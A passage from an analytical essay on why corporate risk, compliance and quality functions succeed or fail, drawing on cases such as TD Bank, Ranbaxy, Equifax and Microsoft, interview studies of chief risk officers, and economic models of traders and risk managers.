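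Banks of this size use software that screens payments for set patterns, called scenarios, and alerts an analyst when one matches. TD added no new scenarios from at least 2014 to late 2022. Its software did not screen most checks or any payments made through a common type of domestic electronic transfer between banks. From January 2018 to April 2024, it left 92 percent of transactions, worth more than $18.3 trillion, unscreened.

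In 2012, staff proposed closing the gap with monitoring scenarios for the electronic transfers, but an executive in the anti-money-laundering department rejected the idea. Others raised the problem in 2019 and 2020 without success. A project to watch high-risk customers more closely stopped in 2016 for lack of resources and again in 2017, partly because of cost, even though a regulator had told the bank to do this work.

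Reusing existing controls could leave a new service almost unmonitored. In 2020 TD applied two existing monitoring scenarios to Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. They flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD's personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in thirty days, so they could almost never trigger either scenario. In 2021 bank executives told the regulator that they were monitoring Zelle.

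Many of the refusals to spend more came from the officers who ran the program. In their self-assessments, the chief anti-money-laundering officer and the US compliance officer both praised their own ability to work within the flat budget. This suggests the bank had taught them to treat low spending as an achievement. More money would not have solved everything. During 2020 the compliance officer regularly received reports that singled out accounts belonging to a money-laundering network. She was the only recipient, but she did not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too.

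Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. One launderer, who had tried many banks, chose TD for most of his money because its rules were the loosest. US authorities fined TD more than $3 billion, including a $450 million penalty from the OCC (2024). The OCC also limited the size of TD's US business. TD then spent $507 million on repairs to its anti-money-laundering controls in fiscal 2025, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*, and $561 million in 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reports that the chief executive expects to finish management's planned repairs in 2027. Compliance staff elsewhere can use these figures in a budget request, though TD's $37.5 million penalty for similar failures in 2013 did not protect its own compliance budget.

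### Three drug makers with a legal veto

None of these bank departments had a veto like that of a drug maker's quality unit. Events at three drug makers suggest how production departments can get around that veto.

GlaxoSmithKline's plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico, made drugs such as the antidepressant Paxil CR and the diabetes drug Avandamet. After an FDA warning letter in 2002, the company sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager, to help correct the violations. According to her lawsuit, she found contaminated water and different drugs mixed in the same bottles, and urged her superiors to stop shipments and tell the FDA. The company continued the shipments and dismissed her in 2003.

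Eckard took her evidence to the FDA and sued under a law that lets private citizens bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. In 2005 US marshals seized stocks of Paxil CR and Avandamet. In 2010 a subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to distributing adulterated drugs, and the company agreed to pay $750 million, of which Eckard received about $96 million. By then the plant had closed. Eckard had never held the veto, but the plant's own quality unit had, and the plant still kept shipping the drugs.

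In 2004 Rajinder Kumar, head of research at the Indian generic drug maker Ranbaxy, asked an executive named Dinesh Thakur to check the test results that the company had given regulators around the world. Thakur concluded that the company had invented many of them. A right to reject is of little use to reviewers who are given invented results. Kumar presented the findings to a committee of directors, but the company kept selling the drugs, and both men left. Thakur contacted the FDA in 2005, and in 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million.

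FDA investigators who visited an Intas plant in western India in late 2022 found bags of shredded quality records and learned that a laboratory analyst had poured acid over torn-up records. The laboratory was destroying evidence even though it is supposed to be the quality unit's independent source of information.

Intas then stopped production at the plant, which had supplied about half of the United States' cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug. A national shortage followed, and some hospitals had to ration treatment. This complicates the case for a veto, because a quality manager at such a plant knows that rejecting a batch may harm patients as well as profits. Her superiors can use that argument against her even when the product is unsafe. The veto would be easier to use if several plants made each essential drug.

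### Equifax and Microsoft: where security sat and what executives rewarded

In 2017 intruders stole personal data on about 148 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. At the time, the company's security chief reported to its top lawyer, so it did not have the reporting line to the CIO that Katz disliked. Equifax had moved security out of the computing department years earlier, after a previous security chief and the CIO fell out.

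House Oversight Committee staff investigated the Equifax breach and concluded that the separation between security and IT had helped cause it. Security staff set the rules and the CIO's staff maintained the systems, but they coordinated poorly. In March 2017 the security staff emailed more than 400 people about a serious flaw in widely used software and told them to patch it within 48 hours. Nobody patched the system that consumers used to dispute their credit reports. Equifax had no complete list of where the software ran, and its scans failed to find it on that system.

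Intruders got into an Equifax system in May 2017. A device that should have inspected the system's traffic could not read it because a security certificate had expired 19 months earlier. When staff renewed the certificate in late July, they noticed the intrusion almost immediately. In 2018 Equifax hired a new CISO who reported to the chief executive. That raised the post's rank, but an accurate list of systems would probably have done more to prevent this theft.

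The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that studied major incidents for the US government, investigated a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen digital key created in 2016 to forge logins and read email at 22 organizations, including the State Department. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused an outage, and had no automatic warning that an old key was still in use. In its 2024 report, the board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Its findings concern the company's priorities and don't depend on any particular security employee having objected and been overruled.

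In response, Microsoft placed deputy CISOs in its engineering groups, and its president told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses. The bonus change gives the heads of revenue units a personal reason to listen to security staff, but it affects much less than a third of total pay, because top executives earn most of their pay in other ways.

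Most evidence about the results of Microsoft's reforms comes from the company's own progress reports, which describe completed work more than harm avoided. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in its SharePoint server software that an earlier patch had not fully closed. One attack cannot show that the reforms failed, especially since the reforms could not quickly remove weaknesses from old code. The review board could not follow up on the reforms because the government had dismissed its members in January 2025.

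### The failures by cause

A risk function can fail because it lacks information, has no right to stop the activity, has that right but does not use it, lacks resources, or suffers retaliation. Most of these cases had more than one cause, so the table separates the main one from the others. Which cause is the main one is a matter of judgment.

| Case | Main cause | Evidence for it | Other causes |
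|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | No right to stop | The CRO could only persuade, and the division's risk officer worked for its head | Withheld information; pay advice the CRO could have used |
| Credit Suisse | Right not used | Risk staff raised limits and approved $2.4 billion in payments | Too few experienced staff |
| TD Bank | No resources | Flat budgets stopped projects that staff had proposed | Unread reports; managers who rejected proposals |
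| Cidra | Retaliation | By her account, the manager urged a halt to shipments before the company dismissed her | Plant's quality unit did not use its veto |
| Ranbaxy | No information | Regulators and reviewers received invented test results | Directors who knew did not stop sales |
| Intas | No information | Staff destroyed quality records | Quality unit failed to control its own laboratory |
| Equifax | No information | Security staff did not know where the flawed software ran | Poor coordination with the CIO's staff |
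| Microsoft | No information | No system warned that an old key still worked | Executives gave security too low a priority |

A remedy for one cause of failure may do nothing for another. If Wells Fargo had given Loughlin a veto over sales goals, he might have used it in 2013, but by February 2015 he thought the problem was shrinking and would probably have let the goals stand. Credit Suisse's risk staff needed a superior who would support a refusal more than they needed another formal right. At TD, a compliance officer with a direct line to the board might have obtained more money if she was willing to report that the flat budget was failing.

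In all three bank cases, the risk function seldom issued a formal refusal, so the business rarely had to overrule one. Tolstedt got a presentation postponed, Credit Suisse's traders got a gentler simulation, and TD's managers shelved projects. This is hard to detect from outside, because a director who asked how often the business had overruled the risk department might have heard "never" at each bank.

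### What inquiries cannot show

An inquiry that examines only companies that failed often cannot refute the defense that other companies behaved the same way. Russ Anderson told American Banker that Wells Fargo was no different from other banks in its sales practices, and that 5,300 firings over five years came to less than one per branch per year. Her arithmetic is right, since the bank had about 6,000 branches, but the number covers only employees the bank caught, and executives had taken steps that reduced how many it flagged. Still, the directors' investigation cannot refute her claim that other banks were the same, because it did not count their firings.

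The same problem affects warning signs. Suppose 40 of a bank's clients exceed their limits for months, and one of them defaults. An investigator who reads only that client's file sees a long series of ignored warnings, but the risk manager saw 40 similar files, and 39 of those clients paid. Ignoring the breaches may still have been a mistake, because a single default can cost billions, but that would have been less obvious at the time than it is afterward.

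Hindsight also changes how people judge a structure. Wells Fargo's managers believed that leaving risk management to the business units had helped the bank get through the 2008 financial crisis in fairly good shape. An investigator writing in 2009 might have recommended the same structure that the directors blamed in 2017. The structure may have suited lending, where a unit loses money when loans go bad, better than sales, where the customer bore much of the harm.

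The people who pay for an inquiry can influence what it covers. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the directors' investigation failed to reach the root causes and largely passed over the board's own role. The directors criticized themselves for centralizing risk too late and accepting vague plans, but they also said they had been misinformed. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice, so her account is missing. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a commentary on Risk.net, notes that the law firm Paul, Weiss did not address who had reviewed quarterly reports on risks from swaps, though US rules required a board or chief executive to do so.

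Settlements and lawsuits can also give a distorted record. TD negotiated its plea agreement with prosecutors, who needed facts that proved a crime and had less reason to record occasions when compliance staff won. Eckard and Thakur both received large rewards for their evidence. The guilty pleas in their cases support their claims about the products, but not necessarily every claim about how their employers treated them.

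A few inquiries contain comparisons, and these deserve more weight. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked other large cloud companies how they protected their keys and found controls that Microsoft lacked. Archegos provides another comparison because it used several banks at once, and Bloomberg reported that Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street rivals. The banks had the same client and faced the same fall in prices, so the client alone cannot explain the difference. Higher margin, faster selling or smaller positions could each explain the rivals' smaller losses, but only the rivals' internal records would show whether their risk staff contributed.

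## What interviews and observation show about gaining influence

Official inquiries follow disasters, so they rarely describe a risk function that got its way. Researchers who interview risk staff or watch them at work can study ordinary decisions, including some that turned out well. But they hear mostly from the risk staff, who may overrate their influence. These studies are much better at explaining how a risk function gets managers to listen than at showing whether the company suffered less harm as a result.

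### Building tools that managers use

At the two UK-based banks that Hall and colleagues followed for five years, risk managers competed with other experts for executives' attention. Earlier research had explained success in this competition mainly by position in the organization and personal contacts, but Hall and colleagues treated toolmaking as central. One likely reason toolmaking matters is that risk managers have to make an effort each time they contact an executive personally, while an executive who relies on a tool such as a monthly report sees the risk figures every month.

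In *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, Mikes (2014) traced how two CROs built such tools outside banking. She held 25 interviews at a Canadian power utility she calls Electroworks and 44 at a family-owned toymaker she calls Magic Toys.

Electroworks first hired four consulting firms, one after another. Each interviewed managers, drew maps of the risks and charged about a quarter of a million dollars, but nothing changed. The company then gave the job to its head of internal audit, whom Mikes calls Robert Lewis. He had no experience of running power lines, so he designed a half-day workshop in which people with that experience would assess the risks themselves.

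Before each workshop, Lewis's staff sent the managers a list of 60 to 70 possible threats and asked them to choose the ten most serious. The staff cut the list to eight or ten. At the workshop, the managers voted anonymously on how much harm each threat could do, how likely it was and how strong the company's controls were. They discussed the results and voted again until they roughly agreed.

The scale for harm ran from one to five, and people from different departments could use it to judge the same event. Lewis gave the example of a 10,000-liter oil spill. A finance manager might vote four, remembering that the last spill cost $10 million to clean up. An environmental specialist who expected significant local damage might vote three. The head of public relations might vote three for a story in a Toronto newspaper and four for national coverage. Each year the chief financial officer approved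 the financial scale, the chief regulatory officer approved the regulatory one, and so on. An executive who disliked a result therefore could not easily blame the risk department's methods the way Credit Suisse's traders did over Archegos.

Electroworks also tied the ratings to project funding. Engineers who wanted funds for a project had to estimate how much risk it would remove per dollar, and they ranked projects by that figure. For example, a $2 million project that would prevent an expected loss of $6 million removes $3 of risk per dollar. It would rank above a $10 million project that would prevent a $15 million loss, which removes $1.50 per dollar. The ranking gave an engineer worried about an old transformer a good reason to describe the danger fully. Lewis's staff had planned twelve workshops a year, but executives liked them so much that the staff held 60 one year.

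The CRO at Magic Toys, a former financial controller whom Mikes calls Carl Hirschman, failed at first. He used so much risk-management jargon that managers threw him out. In 2009 he asked senior managers to discuss four scenarios based on global trends identified by the World Economic Forum, but they put his report in their drawers because nobody could relate to it. He then let managers build scenarios from their own worries and added a final hour in which they had to agree who would do what, and by when. By contrast, the Credit Suisse committee discussed Archegos without setting a deadline. In 2013 Magic Toys held 23 of these scenario sessions, which affected 21 business plans and identified 136 issues that needed action.

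Mikes chose two companies where risk staff had succeeded, so her cases cannot show how often the same methods fail. Counts of workshops and issues measure activity, and a company could log 136 issues without preventing any losses. The failures within the two cases are more informative. The consultants' maps and the borrowed scenarios covered the same kind of subject as the tools that replaced them, but managers had not helped create the maps or scenarios, and nothing depended on the results.

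### Measuring risk or imagining it

Risk staff also have to choose which decisions to try to influence. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, compared two large banks where she held 75 interviews between 2001 and 2005 and observed risk staff at work. She then held 53 interviews at five more banks between 2006 and 2010. The paper uses invented names for all the banks.

Risk staff at Fraser Bank took over most financial risks from the treasury department by arguing that measuring a risk was more professional than judging it from experience. They then combined their measurements of loans, trading and operations into a single figure, economic capital, which estimates the most a business is likely to lose. A bank might set it so that the business has only a 1 percent chance of losing more within a year.

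This figure gave the risk department influence over pay. Suppose two lending units each earn £100 million. The risk department calculates economic capital of £600 million for one and £200 million for the other, and the bank charges each unit 10 percent a year for it. After the charge, the first unit's profit is £40 million and the second's is £80 million. Fraser based managers' pay mainly on growth in this adjusted profit, known as economic profit, so managers had to consider the cost of a risky deal even if the risk department didn't know about it.

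The department had to fight for this influence, and it kept its tool for dividing economic capital among the units only by giving up part of what it had wanted the tool to do. In the 1990s it proposed a new method for dividing the capital. The fastest-growing unit, which also made the largest profit, rejected its share as far too high. For two years the unit's experts criticized the method as unlike anyone else's and accused its designer of a personal vendetta. He and his team eventually left the bank. His successor, a physicist who had worked in that same unit, developed another method with a steering group that included the most powerful units. The group approved it unanimously in 2002. The new method raised the charges for everyone but didn't radically change any division's share.

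Fraser's risk staff also had little say in strategy, because they claimed authority only over risks they could measure. At Bank A, which had the same style, the CRO explained to the board why expected losses had risen but thought it was the directors' job to ask what would happen if conditions changed completely. After the financial crisis, Bank B's director of risk methods gave a similar reason for not having suggested that the board cut its risks: "because it's not my job". Both banks lost heavily. Keeping to measurable risks had protected the risk staff's reputation as experts, and afterward it let them disclaim responsibility.

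Mikes found that Goethebank's risk officers regularly influenced important strategic decisions, while Fraser's did not. Goethebank's risk staff treated their models as rough guides to trends and spent more effort on dangers they could not measure, a style Mikes calls "envisionment". The CRO set the agenda of the board's monthly risk committee. In the insurance division, risk committees spent 15 to 30 minutes on the figures and 45 to 90 minutes on strategic issues that line managers presented. Katz used the same approach when he asked Morgan Guaranty's directors to imagine wrong numbers on a trader's screen.

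This style makes it harder to get managers to act on an alarming figure. During the European insurance crisis of 2002, Goethebank's economic capital figures showed that the insurance division's share portfolio was deteriorating. Managers who had learned to treat risk figures as hints had little reason to act on these, and they did nothing until losses appeared in the accounts. The head of the economic capital team then proposed using his figures to monitor performance. The department that already monitored performance opposed him, and he left the bank.

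Influence through conversation can also fade when business is good. At Bank D, risk officers questioned business heads about why their businesses were growing so fast. One officer described "condition creep", in which terms that nobody would have accepted two years earlier gradually become normal. He found it very hard to be the first to call for restraint, because the heads of local businesses were paid on results. During the financial crisis, capital was scarce and the risk officers gained a larger role in planning. They expected to lose some of it once capital became plentiful again.

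Bank C's CRO combined measurement with a voice in strategy by accepting less accurate numbers. At nine every morning during the crisis, he received a list of the nine positions that could each cost the bank half a billion in a quarter. Other departments waited for an independent check of the prices, which could take months. He risked being wrong, and his list brought him into the board's discussions. By 2010 many people saw him as a likely future chief executive. That is strong evidence of influence, but a risk officer with a chance at the top job may also hesitate to offend the heads of revenue units.

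*Risk Management at Crunch Time*, an earlier study by Mikes, gives some idea of how common each style was. It examined the roles CROs played at fifteen large international banks in the year to June 2007, just before the crisis. Eight CROs stood out for their involvement in strategy, which Mikes judged by signs such as whether they took part in board-level decisions and had a formal process for examining acquisitions. Only four of the eight led departments that had completed many of the twelve modeling projects she asked about. A fifth bank also had advanced models, but its CRO had little involvement in strategy, so good models did not guarantee influence.

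The two bank studies both began interviewing outside the original pair in June 2006, so they may share some banks and should not count as fully independent evidence. One of the eight CROs played a pivotal part in the decision to enter the Chinese market. That CRO clearly had influence, but the example doesn't show that they could have stopped the expansion.

### Doing the menial work

Safety staff in university laboratories oversee scientists who work behind closed doors, many of whom know more about their own experiments than any inspector does. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) compared biosafety officers, who deal with dangerous biological material, with health physicists, who deal with radiation. Both groups enforced safety rules on the same scientists. Both had formal authority but struggled to get the scientists to obey.

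One of the two groups kept doing its menial chores alongside its expert tasks, and the scientists began to comply voluntarily. The other group paid outsiders to do the chores and met the scientists mostly at annual inspections and training. The scientists complained to management, and the second group eventually lost responsibility for the work. Huising concludes that authority came from the relationship with the scientists, and that expertise mattered less than people usually think.

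A new risk function might easily make the same mistake, because dropping the chores to concentrate on expert work looks like the way to gain status. But someone who collects a laboratory's waste every week learns how its people work and can mention an unlabeled bottle before it becomes a violation, whereas an inspector who comes once a year mostly brings criticism. Both groups dealt with the same scientists, so differences between clients cannot explain the result. The hazards and rules did differ, so the chores may not have been the only cause.

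Chores also take time. The three security staff in the hypothetical software company could examine four of the forty launches each month, but only two if they spent half their week installing patches for the product teams. They would gain from this work only if the teams then told them early which two launches were dangerous.

Ethics and compliance officers have to win acceptance too. *Legitimating the legitimate*, an interview study, calls this effort "legitimacy work" and finds that officers use several tactics and that favorable conditions inside a firm can make the work easier. The work is hard partly because people expect business to be about profit, so some managers find ethical questions harder to discuss and easier to ignore, as Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Kansas's *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy,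 study finds* (2017).

*Growth through ethical identity work* (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, 2024), a later study based mainly on interviews, found that these officers feel pulled between personal and impersonal ways of dealing with colleagues. Suppose an officer learns that a salesman she knows well has filed a false expense claim. If she takes his circumstances into account, other employees may be readier to come to her with problems, but nobody can accuse her of favoritism if she applies the rule as she would to a stranger. The laboratory staff who did their own chores gained authority through the personal approach, but their example does not show whether she should take it when someone she knows well breaks a rule.

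Personal influence is also hard to demonstrate to outsiders. LSE's *Final Risk Culture Report*, a study of financial organizations, distinguishes "organic" from "engineered" ways of changing how people treat risk (roughly, conversation from formal programs). It doesn't rank the two, but notes that many people openly support the organic approach while the engineered one is more visible. Regulators can read training records or committee minutes much more easily than they can observe a weekly chat in a laboratory. A risk function that works mainly through relationships may therefore look weak to the prosecutors and examiners whose support it sometimes needs.

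### How much rank matters

Many companies now have a CRO, but survey estimates of the share vary widely. Mikes cites a 2013 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which 96 percent of 446 large organizations had a CRO or an equivalent, up from 78 percent two years earlier. Nearly half were financial firms, which face the most pressure from regulators. A 2010 survey by the AICPA, an American accountants' association, found CROs at 31 percent of global firms.

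Having the title doesn't mean the work goes well. In a 2013 survey by KPMG, another firm that sells advice on risk, two-thirds of respondents expected their companies to spend a larger share of revenue on risk management over the next three years. Yet fewer than half of the senior executives in a KPMG survey thought their company had an effective program. Both results help KPMG and Accenture sell their services, so neither should carry much weight alone.

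The two CROs in Mikes's study of the utility and the toymaker had one or two full-time staff each and did not ask for more formal authority. Toward the end of her research, both companies moved the role one or two steps further from the chief executive, and she found that its influence did not shrink. After Lewis retired from Electroworks in 2012, his successor, whom Mikes calls Larry White, reported to the treasurer. White thought a risk function that depended on orders from the top was vulnerable. He preferred that the chief executive ask managers how their plans could go wrong and send those who didn't know to him.

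This arrangement relies on the chief executive more than White's remark suggests. Managers went to him because she would not decide on their plans until they could answer her question. A new chief executive could end much of his influence by not asking that question, without changing the organization chart. Electroworks had also spent more than ten years making the workshops routine before it lowered the post, and a new risk function could not count on managers being used to them.

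Penman sees rank differently in *Putting the E back in ethics and compliance*, recalling that early ethics officers reported to the chief executive, whereas many of their successors have several layers of management above them. Penman thinks compliance officers lost some influence as programs shifted from values to legal rules. This is the judgment of someone who has spent more than 30 years in the profession and cares about its status. The two views are compatible if direct access matters most while a function is building its tools and reputation. Lewis himself thought a risk team needed one person with enough authority to get it access.

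### Whether a helpful function can still refuse

A function that colleagues welcome because it helps them may lose their goodwill the first time it refuses a request, so its staff may avoid refusing. At the fifteen banks, Mikes saw that CROs who lean too heavily on regulators risk losing credibility as advisers, while those who concentrate on advice risk becoming less able to enforce limits.

The official inquiries seem to support this worry. Russ Anderson worked closely with the Wells Fargo division she was supposed to check, and Credit Suisse put a salesman who knew Archegos well in charge of a risk team. But in both cases the business also employed the risk officers, so dependence on a superior explains their weakness at least as well as friendliness does.

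Hirschman kept his influence at Magic Toys after giving colleagues an unwelcome message. His regular report to the board had a section for his own opinion. In one report, he warned that the company might miss its 11 percent sales growth target because consumer sales had grown by only 8 percent so far that year. The chief financial officer called to say the target was safe. Hirschman disagreed, and the chief financial officer still let the report go to the board.

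This is a weak test of the objection, because the chief financial officer could apparently have held the report back. Hirschman was also urging the company to take more risk, so nobody had to give up a sale or delay a product to satisfy him. He compared his colleagues to people late for a party who were driving at 40 miles an hour where the limit was 70.

Bank E made loans of close to a billion dollars to companies in emerging markets, and one bad loan of that size could have destroyed it. The risk department had to sign off on every deal, and its staff also worked closely with the lenders. The chief credit officer never held a short meeting with the lenders, because he wanted to learn how each of them thought and when enthusiasm for a deal might lead them to hide something. Knowing the lenders well made him a better critic of their proposals.

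The deputy CRO at Bank E once refused a loan to an American sugar company whose accounts looked good, because its business depended on government subsidies. Colleagues grumbled, and nobody congratulated the deputy CRO when the subsidies later ended and the company failed. The refusal held because the bank's rules required the risk department's approval, so it did not depend on the lenders' goodwill. The deputy CRO naturally chose an example in which the refusal proved right. If the bank also refused loans that would have been repaid, the lenders who lost those deals would probably tell different stories.

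Risk functions can also lose authority by keeping their distance from the units they oversee. The laboratory safety staff who appeared mainly at inspections kept their formal authority for a while, but eventually lost their responsibilities because the scientists complained. When a revenue unit asks management to take away a risk function's powers, few people will defend the function if it has never been useful.

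Kaplan and Mikes argue from seven case studies that risk functions need "highly interactive and intrusive dialogues" with managers, because biases keep people from thinking hard about their own risks. A manager who has faced awkward questions from the risk officer at every meeting is less likely to treat a refusal as a betrayal. She also has more chances to change the plan before the officer refuses it.

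Lewis, who both helped managers discuss their risks and later audited them, had a stranger solution. He kept the workshop records confidential and separate from the audit files, and allowed nobody but himself to work on both. In meetings he sometimes wore a baseball cap labelled with his current role. Managers who spoke freely in a workshop had to trust him to disregard what they had said when he audited them.

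## Formal models of when an independent check works

Economists have built models of traders and risk managers to find out when an independent check affects what traders do. In a model they can change one condition, such as the risk manager's pay, and hold everything else fixed, which nobody can do inside a real bank. The results depend on the assumptions, and most of the numbers below are invented to show how the models work.

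### A trader, a risk manager and two assets

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, asked why independent risk departments had failed to restrain traders before the financial crisis. In their model, a trader picks one of two assets, and a risk manager approves or refuses the purchase. There are two equally likely future states. Asset 1 makes money in state 1 and loses it in state 2, and asset 2 does the reverse. Both have the same average value, but asset 1 is riskier, with larger gains and losses.

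Before the trader chooses, everyone sees public news about which state is coming. After she chooses, the risk manager learns what the bank's capital costs that day and makes his decision. The model uses these symbols:

- ρ (rho) is the precision of the news, the probability that it points to the true state. It is above one half.
- g₁ and g₂ are the trader's rewards if asset 1 or asset 2 succeeds. She earns more from the riskier asset, so g₁ is larger than g₂, and she gets nothing if her asset fails.
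- h₁ and h₂ are the risk manager's rewards in the same two cases. He also gets nothing after a failure.
- c is the cost of capital, which counts against the risk manager when he approves a purchase.
- F(x) is the probability that c turns out to be below x.

The cost c gives the risk manager a reason to refuse trades, because each one he approves uses capital that other traders could have used. The economist Stulz explains that real banks similarly set limits for their units or charge them for the risks they take.

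Suppose the news points to state 2. Asset 2 will succeed with probability ρ and asset 1 with probability 1 − ρ. The risk manager approves a purchase if his expected reward exceeds c, so he approves asset 2 with probability F(ρh₂) and asset 1 with probability F((1 − ρ)h₁). The trader earns something only if he approves and the asset then succeeds. She follows the news if

ρ × F(ρh₂) × g₂ > (1 − ρ) × F((1 − ρ)h₁) × g₁

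If this condition fails, she picks the riskier asset whatever the news.

### The condition in numbers

Suppose the news is right 70 percent of the time. The trader earns $100,000 if the safer asset succeeds and $300,000 if the riskier one does. The risk manager earns $50,000 from either. The value of c is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $50,000.

Without a risk manager, the trader would ignore news of state 2, because the riskier asset's 30 percent chance of $300,000 is worth $90,000, while the safer asset's 70 percent chance of $100,000 is worth only $70,000. The risk manager expects $35,000 from the safer asset and $15,000 from the riskier one, so he approves them 70 percent and 30 percent of the time, respectively. This lowers the trader's expected reward to $49,000 for the safer asset and $27,000 for the riskier one, so she picks the safer one.

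The general rule takes two steps. When c is equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum C, F(x) is x/C. If the risk manager also earns the same amount w from either asset, the condition becomes

ρ × (ρw/C) × g₂ > (1 − ρ) × ((1 − ρ)w/C) × g₁

The term w/C cancels, leaving g₁/g₂ < (ρ/(1 − ρ))². The check works only while the ratio of the trader's risky payoff to the safe one stays below this bound. If the risk manager earns twice as much from the riskier asset, the bound halves. Without a risk manager, the bound is ρ/(1 − ρ), because only the trader's own chance of success matters.

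| Precision of the news (ρ) | Bound with no risk manager | Bound with flat pay for the risk manager | Bound if he earns double from the riskier asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

At a precision of 0.6, a risk manager who earns double from the riskier asset is worse than no risk manager. He approves that asset more readily than the safer one even when the news is against it, so he pushes the trader toward the wrong choice. At a precision of 0.55, his check can never work, because the trader's ratio is always above 1.

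When the check works, the trader never proposes the wrong asset, so the risk manager never has to refuse it. In the example, he refuses only well-chosen trades, 30 percent of them, on days when capital is expensive. A director who judged him by how many bad trades he had stopped would conclude that he was useless.

### What makes independence fail

If the trader's bonus for successful risky trades is large enough, the check fails even when the risk manager is entirely independent. At a precision of 0.7, raising her reward for the riskier asset from $300,000 to $600,000 makes her choose it again. The same can happen under unchanged pay contracts if the asset becomes riskier, because she shares in its larger gains but not its larger losses. A bank could cut her bonus, but then she would have less reason to look for good trades.

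Poor information weakens the check because it gives the risk manager less reason to treat the two assets differently. Landier and colleagues show that a bank can always fix this by charging more capital for assets that go against the news. In the example with a precision of 0.6, a surcharge of just over $5,000 is enough. But banks may base such charges on market prices, which can understate risk in a boom. UBS passed its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting for how they used it, according to its own report on its losses.

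The trader can also pay the risk manager to approve, most plausibly with the prospect of a better-paid job on the trading desk. In the example with a precision of 0.7, a favor worth $35,000, due whenever he approves, raises his expected reward from the riskier asset to $50,000, so he always approves it. The trader keeps $90,000 minus $35,000, or $55,000, which is more than the $49,000 she expects from following the news. The more she stands to gain relative to him, the more easily she can afford the favor.

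Raising the risk manager's pay can help here. If he earned $60,000 from each success, the favor would no longer be worth its cost to the trader. In the basic model, though, the level of his pay cancels out, so studies of how much CROs earn do not directly test whether their pay makes them independent.

Landier and colleagues cite the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €5 billion through the trader Jérôme Kerviel, as a real case of collusion. The bank's internal inquiry mentioned collusion by an employee in the department that processed his trades. The paper does not mention a job offer to that employee, so the case supports the general idea of collusion more than the use of a job offer as a bribe.

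### What a refusal costs the person who makes it

The risk manager in this model loses only his share of the trade when he refuses it. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), a model of company auditors, defines independence by how much an auditor loses by rejecting a report. Her loss from accepting a report is the square of the gap between the reported figure and the value she prefers. Her loss from rejecting one is fixed at the square of a number π, so she accepts any report within π of her preferred value. If that value is a profit of $100 million and π is $5 million, a manager who knows both numbers can report $105 million.

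If we add a similar cost to the trading example, the check still works when retaliation is mild. Suppose the precision is 0.7 and each refusal costs the risk manager $10,000 in lost bonuses or prospects. He approves more of everything, but the trader still prefers the safer asset. Once a refusal costs him more than about $24,000, she goes back to the riskier one. Flat pay for the risk manager therefore achieves little if the head of the trading desk can block his promotion.

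### What the reviewer knows

In Landier and colleagues' model, the risk manager receives the same news as the trader. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior and the subordinate both have to work for the information that turns formal authority into real authority. More scrutiny gives the subordinate less reason to investigate, because he expects his superior to overrule him more often. Suppose the superior's chance of learning enough, E, rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the subordinate's, e, falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as a result. The subordinate's share of decisions drops from 81 percent to 25 percent, but the chance that neither of them knows enough to propose anything rises from 9 percent to 25 percent.

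Scrutiny discourages people mainly when they are working on new ideas. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking improves behavior. Most of a compliance officer's sanctions checks are like the embezzlement case, while a review of an unfamiliar product is closer to their model. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) shows that even with new ideas, scrutiny can motivate a subordinate if the superior's own work makes the subordinate's work more productive.

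Aghion and Tirole also find that a firm does best when superiors have more subordinates than they can properly watch. Subordinates trust that an overloaded superior won't interfere, so they work harder on their proposals. An understaffed risk function may give revenue units the same assurance, but a firm has no reason to want this if unexamined proposals can cause disasters.

A superior's right to overrule a subordinate can stop him from telling her what she needs to know. If their interests differ enough, he does better to withhold information that she might use against his project. He would share it if he had the final decision. The loan officer who leaves a tenant's plans out of the file does so for this reason.

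An uninformed superior can still protect herself when some projects would do her real damage. She can refuse every project until the subordinate proves that his would not. The head of security who could examine only four of forty launches could demand test results for the other thirty-six. This works only if she can verify the proof with little effort. Otherwise the subordinate can invent it, as Ranbaxy did with its test results.

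The sooner a product will become obsolete, the sooner a superior should stop investigating and approve it. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate might exploit this by submitting a project late if he expects his superior to dislike it. If so, she should give late proposals more attention. In the invented software company, most launches arrived the afternoon before the deadline, and these late proposals got less attention.

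### Why competing firms may all drop their checks

A firm can go without a risk check even when everyone inside it has good incentives. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2019) models many firms searching for the same profitable trade, which vanishes once enough of them have made it. Each firm decides beforehand whether to have a risk check. The check stops trades that would add to a danger the firm already faces, but it takes time.

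Suppose 100 firms compete for an opportunity with room for 40 trades. A firm takes ten minutes on average to find the opportunity, and a check takes three minutes. The trade suits the firm 80% of the time and earns $2 million. Otherwise it loses $3 million, so an unchecked trade earns $1 million on average.

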